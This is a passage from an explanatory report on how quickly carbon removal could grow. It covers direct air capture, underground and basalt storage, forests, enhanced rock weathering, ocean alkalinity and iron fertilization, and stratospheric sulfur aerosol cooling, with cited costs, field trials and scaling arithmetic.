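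Stratos will be about fourteen times as large as Mammoth. Construction began in May 2023, and Occidental planned to open the plant at the end of 2024 but now expects to open it at the end of 2026 (Hiar 2026, *World’s largest carbon removal plant to open at the end of 2026*). The most recent delay came after the capture process had passed its first tests, when engineers found a fault in a component outside that process (Bush 2026, *Stratos DAC Delay*). Better research would not have made the repair much faster.

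Credits from working plants sell for around $1,000 a tonne, according to Invest Alberta (2025). Airhive, a British company, says its system will capture carbon dioxide for under $500 a tonne, excluding transport and storage. When Climeworks opened its Mammoth plant, it expected later plants to reach $300 to $350 a tonne by 2030, according to Canary Media's *World’s largest direct air capture plant starts sucking CO2 from the sky*.

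The cost of net removal also depends on how much a plant emits. Supplying Mammoth's energy, water and sorbent caused 163 tonnes of emissions during the six-month audit, which left at most 278 tonnes of net removal, or 63 percent of what the plant captured. Climeworks will not start deducting the emissions from building the plant until 2029. If capturing a tonne costs $600 and 63 percent of it counts as net removal, each tonne of net removal costs about $950.

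Several large projects have stalled. The United States set aside $3.5 billion for four air-capture hubs, but *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up* (Schumer, 2026) reports that the government has ended several hub projects and put others on hold. *Demonstration and upscaling* (Nemet, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developer of Project Bison in Wyoming paused it because data centers and cryptocurrency companies were competing for the same clean power. AI may therefore be slowing air capture by using electricity it needs, while also helping to design better sorbents for it.

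Demand for removal credits depends on a few companies. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2026), an independent scientific assessment, reports that Microsoft bought 82 percent of credits from newer removal methods and has recently adjusted the pace of its purchases. In June 2026, Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledged nearly $1 billion for future credits (Hale 2026, *Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledge nearly $1 billion*). At $500 a tonne, that would pay to remove about 2 million tonnes, or 25 minutes of the world's emissions.

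Some companies are looking for other customers. Spiritus, an American air-capture company, now aims to supply oil producers, who inject carbon dioxide to push out more oil. Its first delivery was just over 2 kilograms, according to Pollution Online's *Spiritus Delivers First-Ever Air-Captured CO2 For Enhanced Oil Recovery*.

### Counting the doublings

The time needed to reach 1 Gt a year depends on the starting point and on how often the industry doubles. The number of doublings is:

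log₂(1,000,000,000 ÷ tonnes a year at the start)

| Starting point | Doublings to 1 Gt | Doubling every 3 years | Every year | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes captured in 2025 (1,500) | 19.3 | 58 years | 19 years | 10 years |
| Orca and Mammoth at design capacity (40,000) | 14.6 | 44 years | 15 years | 7 years |
| Stratos at design capacity as well (540,000) | 10.9 | 33 years | 11 years | 5 years |

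Going from 1 Gt to 10 Gt takes another 3.3 doublings, which adds 10 years, a little over 3 years or 20 months, depending on the doubling time. The bottom row is the most useful if Stratos works, because that single plant would account for more than eight doublings of today's actual output.

Smith and colleagues found that air capture grew 18-fold between 2023 and 2025, doubling about every six months, but from a base of only about 80 tonnes. All the newer removal methods together have grown by about 40 percent a year, doubling roughly every two years, and nearly all of that growth came from charcoal buried in soil and from capture at ethanol plants. In recent years, actual increases in removal have reached only about a fifth of the capacity companies had projected.

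Fast doubling requires companies to start plants long before they need them. If the industry grows steadily, the capacity under construction, as a multiple of what is already running, is:

2^(construction time ÷ doubling time) − 1

If plants take three and a half years to build, like Stratos, and the industry doubles every year, companies must have about ten times as much capacity under construction as in operation. Doubling every six months would require 127 times as much, which nobody would finance. With one-year construction, the ratios fall to 1 and 3. A small plant, at least, can be built in a year. The Canadian company Deep Sky opened its Alpha test center in Alberta 12 months after breaking ground, according to its *History Made* (2025). It delivered the first verified credits about ten months later to Microsoft and Royal Bank of Canada, according to Reuters' *Canadian company delivers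 North America’s first direct air capture carbon credits* (2026).

With doublings every six months, engineers would also have to deliberately repeat Climeworks' gamble by designing and ordering two more generations of plants before the first had run for a single winter. AI could reduce the risk by simulating each design and comparing data from thousands of containers, but a flaw that took two years to appear would by then be in fifteen out of sixteen plants.

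The growth should bring the price down. If costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling, as they did for solar modules, 11 doublings would take the price from $1,000 a tonne to about $90. If they fall by 10 percent, the price would be about $310. The $90 figure is probably too optimistic unless energy use also falls, because 2 MWh of electricity alone would cost $80.

### Putting it underground

Storage may be harder to expand than capture because it depends on suitable rock, which can't be manufactured. The usual method is to pump compressed carbon dioxide into porous rock at least 800 meters down, where the pressure keeps the gas almost as dense as a liquid. Salty water already fills the pores, and a layer of rock that fluids can barely pass through stops the gas from rising.

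At a typical density of 0.65 tonnes per cubic meter, the volume for 10 Gt is:

10 billion tonnes ÷ 0.65 ≈ 15 billion cubic meters a year

The world uses about 100 million barrels of oil a day, or roughly 6 billion cubic meters a year, and the storage industry would have to handle about two and a half times that volume of carbon dioxide. Drilling companies have some experience with such volumes, because oil fields produce around three barrels of salty water with each barrel of oil, and operators pump most of it back down. That water largely refills the space left by extracted oil and water, whereas carbon dioxide usually goes into rock that is already full of fluid, which raises the pressure.

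ExxonMobil's Rose project near Beaumont, Texas, would inject 4 million tonnes of CO2 a year through three wells (Bush, 2026, *Milestone, ExxonMobil Advance Texas CCS Permits Under RRC*). At that rate, storing 10 Gt a year would take about 7,500 wells, far fewer than the oil and gas industry drills every year. But the Rose site covers more than 13,000 acres (Oil & Gas Journal, 2025, *ExxonMobil advances Rose carbon storage project in Texas with Class VI permits*), and 2,500 such sites would cover about 130,000 square kilometers, the area of Greece, though owners could still farm most of the surface. Sites would also need replacing as they fill up. Another Texas project, South Midland, would inject a million tonnes a year for only 12 years, and storing 10 Gt a year would fill about 840 sites of that size every year.

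Pressure limits how close together injection sites can be. Too much pressure can crack the rock above, cause small earthquakes or push salty water up old wells. Two projects in the same layer of rock raise each other's pressure, even if many kilometers apart. Operators can pump water out to make room, but they must then dispose of it. Virginia Palacios of Commission Shift, a Texas watchdog group, warned The Texas Tribune (2025) that carbon storage would be yet another form of injection into rock where the pressure is already too high.

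Monitoring catches some problems. In October 2024, an ethanol plant in Decatur, Illinois, stopped injecting carbon dioxide after its operator detected fluid moving in the storage reservoir. Injection resumed in September 2025, and Smith and colleagues treat the pause as the main reason carbon removal at ethanol plants fell that year. An industry with thousands of sites would need spare wells to allow for such stoppages.

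Suitable rock would last a long time, though there may be less of it than people once thought. In 2025 Matthew Gidden and colleagues excluded places with a high risk of earthquakes, leaks or harm to people and nature, and estimated that the remaining sedimentary rock could store about 1,460 Gt of CO2. Filling it at 10 Gt a year would take 146 years and undo about 0.7 °C of warming, only half of what is needed to return from 2.8 °C to 1.5 °C.

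### Turning the gas into stone

Basalt, a volcanic rock, could provide much more room. Climeworks' partner Carbfix dissolves Mammoth's carbon dioxide in water and injects it at least 350 meters down. The acidic water dissolves calcium, magnesium and iron out of the rock, and these combine with the carbon dioxide to form solid minerals. Tests at the site indicate that all of the gas turns to stone within two years. The injected water is heavier than the groundwater and sinks, so the site does not need a perfect seal above it.

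The drawback is that Carbfix needs around 25 tonnes of water to dissolve a tonne of carbon dioxide. Storing 10 Gt a year would take 250 cubic kilometers, about 6 percent of all the fresh water people withdraw. Mammoth used far more, nearly 1,600 tonnes of water per tonne captured, but that includes water used by the power station. Seawater also works in laboratory tests, and most of the seabed is basalt, so coastal and offshore sites might not need fresh water.

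Companies are beginning to sell this kind of storage outside Iceland. The company 44.01, founded in Oman, sold the removal of 20,932 tonnes in October 2026, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, according to *Oman’s 44.01 secures $11.7mn carbon-removal offtake deals* (Gulam, 2026). The price was $11.7 million, or about $560 a tonne.

### Pipelines, permits and neighbors

A capture plant can stand directly above its storage site, because the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air is much the same everywhere. Mammoth's pipeline is less than 300 meters long. Ethanol plants and cement kilns cannot be moved, so they need longer pipelines. Summit Carbon Solutions planned to collect carbon dioxide from 30 ethanol plants in the American Midwest and pipe it to North Dakota, but construction was suspended until 2028 because of local opposition.

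The opponents have some reason to worry. In 2020 a carbon dioxide pipeline broke near Satartia, Mississippi, and the gas, which is heavier than air, settled over the village. About 200 people had to leave and 45 went to the hospital. Building capture plants next to the storage wells avoids most of this risk, but then each site needs rock that can store the gas, clean power and willing neighbors.

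Texas is trying to approve carbon storage wells faster, and in November 2025 the federal government let the state issue the permits itself. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, handles them with four technical reviewers, three engineering specialists and a geoscientist, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). Such a small office might struggle with hundreds of applications. AI could do much of the reading and modeling, but it could not supply missing measurements of the rock.

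Faster approval has already caused objections. Wayne Christian, one of the Railroad Commission of Texas' three elected commissioners, complained that the agency had approved storage permits without a public vote (Railroad Commission of Texas, *Commissioner Wayne Christian Calls for Public Vote on Future Class VI Permits*). Residents near Beaumont, where ExxonMobil is preparing to inject carbon dioxide, fear for their safety (Foxhall, 2026, *As Texas embraces carbon storage, a Black community questions the risks*). In Louisiana, the governor paused new storage applications in 2025, and the Livingston Parish council voted unanimously against wells and pipelines there. Carbfix gave up a large planned site in the Icelandic town of Hafnarfjörður the same year after residents objected, even though the injected carbon dioxide would have turned to stone.

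### If robots did the building

Automated industry would remove the need for millions of construction workers and could produce sorbent containers, compressors and drilling rigs as fast as it could get materials. Power would also be less of a problem, because removing 10 Gt of CO2 a year would take 20,000 TWh, an average of 2.3 TW, which is about an eighth of what Binder's 18 TW fleet of solar film would supply. If permits were no obstacle, doubling capacity every year would be plausible, and doubling it every six months might be possible once plants took only a few months to build.

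As with solar farms, the high interest rates of a fast-growing economy would add to the cost. At an interest rate of 30 percent, the construction cost of a plant like Stratos would rise from $220 to about $780 per tonne of CO2 captured. Robots would have to build the plant for less than a third of today's price to keep the cost per tonne the same. Whoever pays for removal would therefore have a reason to wait until growth slowed.

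The rock would respond to injection no faster than it does now. Robots could drill a thousand test wells at once and show within months where the pores are and how easily fluid moves through them. But the pressure from a large project spreads over many years, and some faults can be detected only when it reaches them. Operators could start with low injection rates at many sites and raise them as they learned more, which would take more wells but less time than proving one site after another.

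Robots might also make it cheap to store carbon dioxide far out at sea, in sandstone or basalt under the ocean floor. Floating solar farms or wind turbines could power capture plants above the wells. Salt, storms and repairs make this too expensive now. The owners would still need a license from whichever government controls the seabed, but they would have far fewer people to persuade because nobody would live nearby.

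## Carbon removal with forests, crops, crushed rock and seawater

Plants, rock and seawater can take up carbon dioxide without fans or furnaces, because sunlight or a spontaneous chemical reaction supplies most of the energy. But these methods need enormous areas or amounts of material, and the carbon they remove is hard to measure.

Smith and colleagues estimate that new forests, which do nearly all of today's removal, took up 2.2 Gt a year between 2014 and 2023 (1.8 to 2.6 Gt across models). The rate has hardly changed since the mid-2010s. Newer methods together removed 2.04 million tonnes in 2025, about a thousandth as much. Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* reports that total removal would have to reach 8.75 Gt a year by 2050 to keep the 1.5 °C target within reach.

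### Forests fill up

If a young forest takes up 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare each year, removing 10 billion tonnes a year would take a billion hectares of new forest. That is an area about the size of Canada, or more than 60 percent as large as the world's cropland. Real uptake rates vary widely with climate and soil.

The uptake doesn't last, because decay catches up with growth as the trees mature. If the uptake continues for 50 years, the forest stores 500 Gt, enough to undo about 0.22 °C of warming. After that the forest removes little more, but people must protect it for as long as the carbon is meant to stay stored.

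The models behind the 2.2 Gt estimate leave out fire and drought, so actual removal is probably lower. Brendan Byrne and colleagues estimated from satellite measurements that Canada's 2023 wildfires released about 650 million tonnes of carbon, or 2.4 Gt of carbon dioxide. That is slightly more than all the world's new forests remove in a year. Burned forest usually grows back, but this takes decades.

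If nurseries could supply the seedlings, 750,000 robots each planting 10,000 a day could cover a billion hectares in 200 days, at 1,500 trees per hectare. The trees would still grow no faster than if people had planted them.

### Burning crops and burying the carbon

Harvesting plants and storing their carbon elsewhere avoids the forest's ceiling, because the land can grow another crop. In bioenergy with carbon capture, a power station burns the plants, captures the carbon dioxide from its exhaust and sends it underground. Dry plant matter is about half carbon, and each tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the power station captures 90 percent:

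0.5 × 3.67 × 0.9 ≈ 1.65 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of dry biomass

Removing 10 Gt a year would take about 6 Gt of biomass, twice the world's grain harvest. At a good yield of 10 dry tonnes per hectare, growing this biomass would occupy 600 million hectares, or 0.06 hectares for each tonne removed per year.

The power stations would also generate perhaps 8,000 TWh of electricity, whereas direct air capture on the same scale would use 20,000 TWh. But direct air capture run on solar power needs much less land. A hectare of solar farm produces about 1,000 MWh a year, enough to capture 500 tonnes from the air at 2 MWh a tonne, compared with about 16 tonnes for a hectare of energy crops. If robots made the machines cheap, energy crops would be a poor use of good land. Straw, sawdust and manure would still be worth using, since they need no extra fields.

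Today's industry consists of three American ethanol plants, which captured 0.51 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025. Their net effect depends on which emissions are counted. If the ethanol would have been made anyway, emissions from capturing and storing the CO2 cancel 2 to 13 percent of the removal. Smith and colleagues cite a case in which total emissions, including those from growing the corn, clearing land and making the ethanol, are 1.68 tonnes for every tonne captured.

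Biochar, which is charcoal buried in soil, removed 1.46 million tonnes, more than the ethanol plants did. About two thirds of that carbon came from wood, so trees had taken it out of the air in earlier years.

### Three tonnes of rock for one of carbon dioxide

Enhanced weathering means spreading crushed rock that reacts with carbon dioxide and locks it up in dissolved or solid form. The gas dissolves in soil water and makes a weak acid, which attacks the rock. For wollastonite, a simple calcium mineral, the reaction is:

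CaSiO₃ + 2CO₂ + 3H₂O → Ca²⁺ + 2HCO₃⁻ + H₄SiO₄

The carbon ends up as dissolved bicarbonate (HCO₃⁻). Rivers carry this to the ocean, where it can stay for thousands of years. A tonne of wollastonite can take up 0.76 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but large deposits are rare. Basalt is common but contains less calcium and magnesium. *Exploring carbon dioxide removal strategies to help decarbonise Europe using high-resolution modelling* (2026) assumes 3.33 tonnes of basalt for each tonne of carbon dioxide removed, which is close to the best case.

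Removing 1 Gt a year therefore takes 3.3 Gt of basalt, about twice the 1.6 Gt of crushed stone that the United States produces annually. Removing 10 Gt takes 33 Gt, nearly four times as much as the coal mined worldwide each year. In the same modeling study, Europe could remove 43 million tonnes a year with 141 million tonnes of rock. European copper mines already discard several times that much, so the mining industry has experience handling such tonnages, although not all waste rock would react well.

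Spreading 33 Gt of rock at 50 tonnes per hectare would cover about 670 million hectares every year, roughly 40 percent of all cropland. Farmers who already use rock powder apply less than a tonne per hectare, according to the Thünen Institute's *Enhanced rock weathering is not yet a reliable climate protection measure*, which warns that too much could harm soils. Pale or dark powder over such an area would also directly warm or cool the planet by changing how much sunlight the ground reflects, as *Removing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Using Large Land Or Ocean Areas* (2025) points out.

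Grinding takes less energy than one might expect. Engineers estimate it with Bond's rule:

kilowatt-hours per tonne = 10 × *W* × (1/√*P* − 1/√*F*)

*W* measures how hard the rock is to grind and is about 20 for basalt. *F* and *P* are the grain sizes before and after grinding, in micrometers. Grinding 1-centimeter gravel into 20-micrometer powder takes about 43 kilowatt-hours per tonne of rock, or 0.14 MWh per tonne of carbon dioxide removed. The rule tends to underestimate the energy needed for very fine powders, but even three times as much would be well below the 2 MWh per tonne of carbon dioxide for direct air capture.

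Halving the grain size doubles the rock's reactive surface area but adds only about 40 percent to the grinding energy. Cheap power could therefore speed up weathering by allowing finer grinding, up to the point where the dust becomes dangerous to breathe. The weathering rate is hard to predict because estimates of how fast basalt reacts in neutral water differ more than a hundredfold. A grain that would dissolve in five years at the highest rate would take about 600 years at the lowest.

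### What happened in the fields

Measured carbon removal has mostly been far below the best case. In 2019 researchers spread 50 tonnes per hectare of glacial rock flour, a natural powder from Greenland, on a sandy Danish farm. Dietzen, Rizzi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced weathering of glacial rock flour*, estimate that 56 percent of it dissolved in five years and took up 3.2 to 4.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. That is 0.06 to 0.10 tonnes per tonne of rock, compared with a theoretical maximum of 0.25 for this powder.

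*Evidence for carbon dioxide removal via enhanced rock weathering with steel slag* (Maxbauer, Milliken and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Minnesota in which researchers spread about 25 tonnes of basalt or 5 tonnes of slag per hectare and sampled the soil water for three summers. The slag removed carbon on acidic soil but had no significant effect on neutral soil. The basalt had no significant effect anywhere, perhaps because it was closer to sand than to powder.

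*Insights from a Two-Year Field Trial of Enhanced Weathering with basalt* (Rinder, Inselsbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports more plant growth on an alpine grassland but no detectable rise in alkalinity, the capacity of water to neutralize acid, which indicates how much bicarbonate it carries. In a more encouraging Yale experiment that treated a whole watershed, the stream showed a signal of carbon removal within one growing season, according to Remineralize the Earth's *A Watershed Reveals Carbon Removal, Soil Buffering, and Metal Stabilization* (2026), though that group promotes rock dust.

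*Enhanced weathering for carbon dioxide removal* (Munir, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reviews field trials since 2022 and reports removal of about 0.01 to 2 tonnes per hectare a year. Even at the top of that range, treating all the world's cropland would remove only about 3 Gt a year.

Rock can also dissolve without removing any carbon. Vienne, Frings and colleagues (2026) grew maize for 101 days in large pots with up to 200 tonnes of basalt per hectare (*Weathering without realizing inorganic CO2 removal revealed through base cation monitoring*). The basalt weathered, but the soil kept the calcium and magnesium and released acid in exchange, which turned bicarbonate back into carbon dioxide.

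Acid deeper in the soil can also destroy bicarbonate. Farmers in western Denmark have spread lime on former heathland for about a century, and lime sends alkalinity downward much as silicate rock does. Jessen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) found in *Subsoil acidity causes long delays in inorganic carbon sequestration by Enhanced Weathering* that the alkalinity had penetrated only 2 meters. It will need another 30 to 100 years to reach the groundwater at 5 meters, and until then the acidic subsoil will keep destroying the bicarbonate. The delay varies a great deal between sites because it is shorter where there is more rain or the subsoil is less acidic, but better grinding would not reduce it.

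Specialists surveyed by Buma, Dietzen and colleagues in *Expert elicitation on agricultural enhanced weathering reveals carbon dioxide removal potential* expected 27 to 39 percent of the potential removal in the American Midwest to last, depending on the material. Their average estimates of worldwide potential were 0.2 to 0.7 Gt a year for each material. One expert's best guess for a single material was as high as 4 Gt a year, while some thought enhanced weathering could cause more emissions than it removed.

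### Alkali for the ocean

Adding alkali directly to the sea avoids the soil. The alkali turns carbon dioxide dissolved in the water into bicarbonate, so the surface water absorbs more carbon dioxide from the air. It also makes the water less acidic.

Lime is one possible alkali. Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide takes about 0.8 tonnes of lime, which is made from 1.4 tonnes of limestone. The kiln's operator has to capture and store the 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide that the limestone gives off. To remove 10 Gt of carbon dioxide a year, ships would have to spread 8 Gt of lime, twice the mass of the world's annual cement production and about two thirds of the cargo that ships now carry in a year. Making sodium hydroxide requires no limestone, but using the chemical industry's entire annual output of it would remove less than 0.1 Gt.

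| Method, removing 10 Gt a year | Main material per year | Land |
|---|---|---|
| New forest | seedlings, planted once | 1,000 million hectares |
| Bioenergy with capture | 6 Gt of dry biomass | 600 million hectares |
| Basalt on fields, best case | 33 Gt of rock | 670 million hectares, still farmed |
| Lime in the ocean | 14 Gt of limestone | quarries and kilns |
| Direct air capture | up to 0.14 Gt of sorbent | about 21 million hectares, with solar farms |

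In August 2025 a team led by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) released 65,000 liters of sodium hydroxide, along with a red dye, into the Gulf of Maine over six hours. A research ship, satellites and underwater robots tracked the patch for about five days. WHOI's *Preliminary results from the first EPA-permitted ocean alkalinity enhancement (OAE) field trial* (2026) reports no significant difference in plankton, fish larvae or lobster larvae between the patch and the water around it. The team did not measure effects on larger animals. According to LOC-NESS's *Ocean trial finds no evidence of harm to marine life* (2026), the release removed up to 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is less than one American emits in a year.

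The US Environmental Protection Agency took a year to review this six-hour experiment. Carbon removal is also slow, because surface water usually needs months to absorb all the extra carbon dioxide that the alkali lets it hold. If the water sinks first, the rest of the absorption may be delayed until it resurfaces. Ships also have to spread alkali thinly, because too much in one place can harm organisms or make minerals precipitate, which undoes some of the effect. Robot ships would make spreading alkali cheaper, but they could not make the water absorb carbon dioxide much faster.

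### A little iron, a lot of plankton

Iron fertilization needs very little material. In parts of the ocean, plankton have plenty of other nutrients but too little iron, so adding iron causes a bloom that takes up carbon dioxide. A small share of the dead plankton sinks deep enough to keep its carbon out of the air for a century or more.

Buesseler, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *The case for ocean iron fertilization field trials*, suggest that each tonne of iron can cause more than 1,000 tonnes of carbon to sink. If a tenth of that carbon, the open-ocean average, gets below 500 to 1,000 meters, storing 1 Gt of carbon dioxide takes about 2.7 million tonnes of iron, which is as much metal as steelmakers produce in half a day.

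Between 1993 and 2009, researchers ran 13 experiments that added iron to the ocean. Each used 350 to 4,000 kilograms of iron on a patch of up to 300 square kilometers, which researchers monitored for 10 to 40 days. Blooms appeared, but only one experiment had adequate instruments to track particles into the deep ocean. Buesseler and colleagues want new trials that cover over 1,000 square kilometers and last at least three to six months, so that scientists can observe a bloom die and the water recover.

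The main objection to iron fertilization is that plankton grown on the added iron also use up nitrate and phosphate that currents would otherwise have carried to other food chains. Yu, Moore and colleagues (2026) simulated ten ocean regions over 60 years in *Climate benefit and ecological cost trade-offs for ocean iron fertilization*. The Southern Ocean recovered fairly quickly after fertilization stopped, according to AlphaGalileo's *Adding iron to the ocean can remove CO2*, but fertilizing the equatorial Pacific could reduce plankton far away. *Ocean iron fertilization may amplify climate change pressures on marine animal biomass* (2023) projected that tropical fisheries would suffer within about 20 years.

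Competition also limits carbon removal by seaweed. *Efficacy of seaweed-based carbon dioxide removal reduced by iron limitation* (Berger, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2026) finds that seaweed runs short of iron and takes nutrients from plankton, which then absorb less carbon.

### Measuring carbon without a pipe

An air-capture plant can measure the carbon it captures with a meter on a pipe, but researchers working on a field or in the sea have to estimate how much carbon would have moved anyway and subtract it. Fifty tonnes of crushed rock per hectare is only about 1 percent of the soil in the top 30 centimeters, so it is easy to miss the rock slowly dissolving. One method uses the titanium in the rock, which stays in the soil when calcium and magnesium wash out. Researchers use the extra titanium in a sample to calculate how much rock it originally received, and the missing calcium and magnesium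 to calculate how much has dissolved.

Different methods of measuring weathering can give very different results. An earlier analysis of the Danish rock flour found that 7.9 percent had weathered after about three years, whereas the titanium method gave 56 percent after five. Dietzen and colleagues think the earlier method missed material that rain had already washed away. Changes in plants and soil can also outweigh the mineral effect. The treated Danish plots gained organic carbon equal to another 18.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. In another experiment, Jones, Lancastle and colleagues (2026), in *Ecosystem responses determine the effectiveness of enhanced rock weathering for climate mitigation*, calculated a net emission of 2 tonnes per hectare a year, with an uncertainty of 4. The specialists Buma and colleagues consulted put the typical measurement error at about 100 percent.

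AI can already reduce the number of samples needed. The weathering company Terradot and Microsoft built a model that combines the internal data of a weather-forecasting AI with information about soil and rock. *From Weather to Enhanced Weathering* (Munukutla, Oviedo and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 264 fields in Brazil and the United States, each time predicting fields left out of its training data. With two samples from each field, the model found 63 percent of the ten fields with the highest removal, compared with 49 percent for sampling alone. Needing fewer samples could save a lot of money, because measurement accounts for a third to over half of the cost of enhanced weathering.

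Without samples, the model estimated poorly how much carbon a new field would remove. Its average error was 1.78 tonnes per hectare a year, compared with 1.96 when the researchers shuffled the weather data to make them useless. The same design worked very well on natural weathering, with over 190,000 training examples instead of about 5,000. Munukutla and colleagues expect the industry to collect enough data within a few years. A smarter model might need fewer examples, but none of these fields has a record long enough to show what happens in the subsoil after 30 years. Old limed fields could fill part of that gap, and AI could search a century of farm records for more places like the Danish heath. That would be much quicker than waiting for new ones.

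Researchers at the University of Manchester are building physics-informed AI for ocean carbon removal, which learns from data but must obey physical laws such as the conservation of mass. *Using AI To Accelerate Analysis Of The Effectiveness And Risks* (2025) describes their plans to test removal methods virtually, including fertilization with engineered nanoparticles of iron, silica or aluminum. *Potential use of engineered nanoparticles in ocean fertilization*, which draws on 123 studies, suggests that such particles could overcome two weaknesses of ordinary fertilizer: plankton absorb little of it, and little of the resulting growth sinks.

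Such a model could screen out bad particles with little effort. It can't easily fill in processes that nobody has measured, and Buesseler and colleagues report that 19 leading climate models omit 10 of the 12 key processes that carry carbon downward. The long trials they propose would provide the missing data.

### Better plants and microbes

Superhuman biology might do more for these methods than better measurement would. Seeds already copy themselves faster than any factory could. Wheat returns about 40 times the seed sown, so one tonne of a new variety could produce enough seed for 17 million hectares after four harvests, and for more than all the world's wheat fields after five. Even in the research-only case, a better plant could spread within a few years with existing farm machinery.

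Good crops store around 1 percent of the sunlight they receive in a year, while the theoretical maximum is about 5 percent. In 2019 Paul South and colleagues gave tobacco plants a shortcut around a wasteful step in photosynthesis, and the plants grew about 40 percent more in field trials. At the theoretical maximum, a hectare of energy crops could capture about 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Solar-powered air capture on the same area would still remove six times as much, but crops don't have to be built in factories.

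Faster growth increases carbon removal less in forests. Trees that grow twice as fast reach their maximum carbon storage in 25 years instead of 50, and that maximum rises only if they also grow bigger or rot more slowly. Plants with corky, slow-rotting roots could leave more carbon in the soil. But stable soil organic matter contains about one part nitrogen to twelve parts carbon, so storing 1 Gt of carbon dioxide this way would tie up 23 million tonnes of nitrogen, a fifth of what farmers now apply as fertilizer each year.

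Microbes might speed up the slow weathering of crushed rock. *From silicates to soil carbonates* describes a 63-day experiment in which a strain of the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* increased the minerals released by weathering and the carbonate stored in soil under soybeans. An engineered strain might do much better, but it would still need about three tonnes of basalt for every tonne of carbon dioxide removed, and it would not neutralize the acid in a deep subsoil.

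Living things are also slow to test and even harder to recall once released. Researchers in New York engineered an American chestnut to resist the blight that had nearly wiped out the species. In 2020 they asked the US Department of Agriculture for permission to release it, and five years later the department had still not made a final decision. Meanwhile, many of the trees grew poorly in field plots, and the researchers discovered they had been testing a different genetic line from the one they intended. AI would probably have caught the mix-up, but the poor growth showed only after years outdoors.

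Sterile trees would be less likely to spread, but they could not reseed themselves after a fire. Bacteria and plankton are riskier because they multiply quickly and share genes. Some of the danger is unavoidable, because carbon stays stored only if nothing eats it. Plankton designed to sink fast would remove food from surface waters, much as iron fertilization removes nutrients from distant waters.

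AI might make land easier to find by changing what people eat. Grazing occupies more than 3 billion hectares. If lab-grown meat freed a third of that, and the freed land were wet enough for trees, the billion hectares of forest would fit without using any cropland. This would also require herders to give up the land and people to like the meat.

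## Cooling the Earth with stratospheric aerosols

Carbon removal is slow mainly because it has to handle billions of tonnes of gas, rock or plants. Stratospheric aerosol injection could cool the planet noticeably with a few million tonnes of material a year. It would only offset the warming, not remove the greenhouse gases that cause it, but no other method could lower the global temperature as quickly.

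### Copying a volcano

In the usual proposal, aircraft release sulfur dioxide about 20 kilometers up. Over the next few weeks the gas reacts to form sulfuric acid, which condenses into droplets that scatter some sunlight back to space. *On Nucleation Pathways and Particle Size Distribution Evolutions* puts the most effective droplet size at 200 to 300 nanometers, a little less than the wavelength of visible light. Larger droplets reflect less light per tonne and fall sooner. Near the ground, rain would wash the droplets out within days, but the stratosphere is dry, according to SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight. Stratospheric winds spread the droplets around the world, and the droplets sink out within a year or two.

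Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, assume that each million tonnes of sulfur released per year keeps out 0.25 watts of sunlight per square meter, and that each watt per square meter lowers the temperature by 0.8 °C. Cooling the planet by 1 °C then takes 5 million tonnes of sulfur a year:

5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 1 °C

Cooling the Earth by 1 °C would take 10 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, or 1 million tonnes for each 0.1 °C. Undoing 0.1 °C of warming by carbon removal would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 220,000 times as much, although people would have to remove it only once. Sulfur doubles in weight when it burns to sulfur dioxide, so 1 °C of cooling would need 5 million tonnes of sulfur a year. That is easy to get, because the world produces about 85 million tonnes a year, mostly as a by-product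 of refining oil and gas.

The figure of 0.25 watts is uncertain. Smith and Wagner list other estimates ranging from 0.15 to more than 2, depending on the model and where the gas enters the stratosphere. Each extra tonne also cools a little less than the one before, because crowded droplets collide and merge.

The best evidence comes from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines. It released around 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide and cooled the planet by about 0.5 °C for a couple of years, according to *Why field experiments will be necessary to understand stratospheric aerosol injection*, from Reflective, which funds research on aerosol cooling. *How Hard Is It to Dim the Sun?* (2025), from Columbia University's State of the Planet, gives nearly 1 °C, which is well above most estimates of the average global cooling.

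The Pinatubo eruption leaves little doubt that sulfate cools the planet quickly, but it is weaker evidence of what a program lasting decades would do. *Climate Response to Volcano-like Pulse Versus Sustained Stratospheric Aerosol Forcing* notes that volcanic sulfate typically stays up for only one to two years, so the oceans don't have time to adjust fully. The same dimming would cool the planet more if it continued. However, steady releases keep adding acid to existing droplets, which makes them too large. Some climate models still fail to reproduce the droplets that formed after Pinatubo.

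### Aircraft that can fly high enough

Smith and Wagner asked aircraft and engine makers what could carry the sulfur. Modified business jets, which an earlier study had recommended, can't fly above about 16 kilometers. Fighters reach 18 kilometers only in brief record-setting climbs. Balloons and large guns could carry the sulfur, but they would cost more than ten times as much as a new aircraft.

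They therefore sketched an aircraft called SAIL. It would weigh about as much as a narrow-body airliner but have twice the wing area and four engines instead of two. It would carry 25 tonnes of molten sulfur and burn it on board, so that half the weight of the sulfur dioxide would come from oxygen in the air. It would release gas for only one hour of each five-hour flight.

The plan allows seven years and $2.35 billion for development. Eight aircraft then release 0.2 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide in the first year, and the annual amount rises by 0.2 million tonnes each year after that. By year 15, a fleet of 95 aircraft makes about 60,000 flights a year and keeps the planet 0.3 °C cooler than it would otherwise be. The program costs about $36 billion through year 15, or roughly $1,400 per tonne of sulfur dioxide. For the same money, Occidental could build about 28 air-capture plants like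 Stratos, which together would capture as much carbon dioxide each year as the world emits in three hours.

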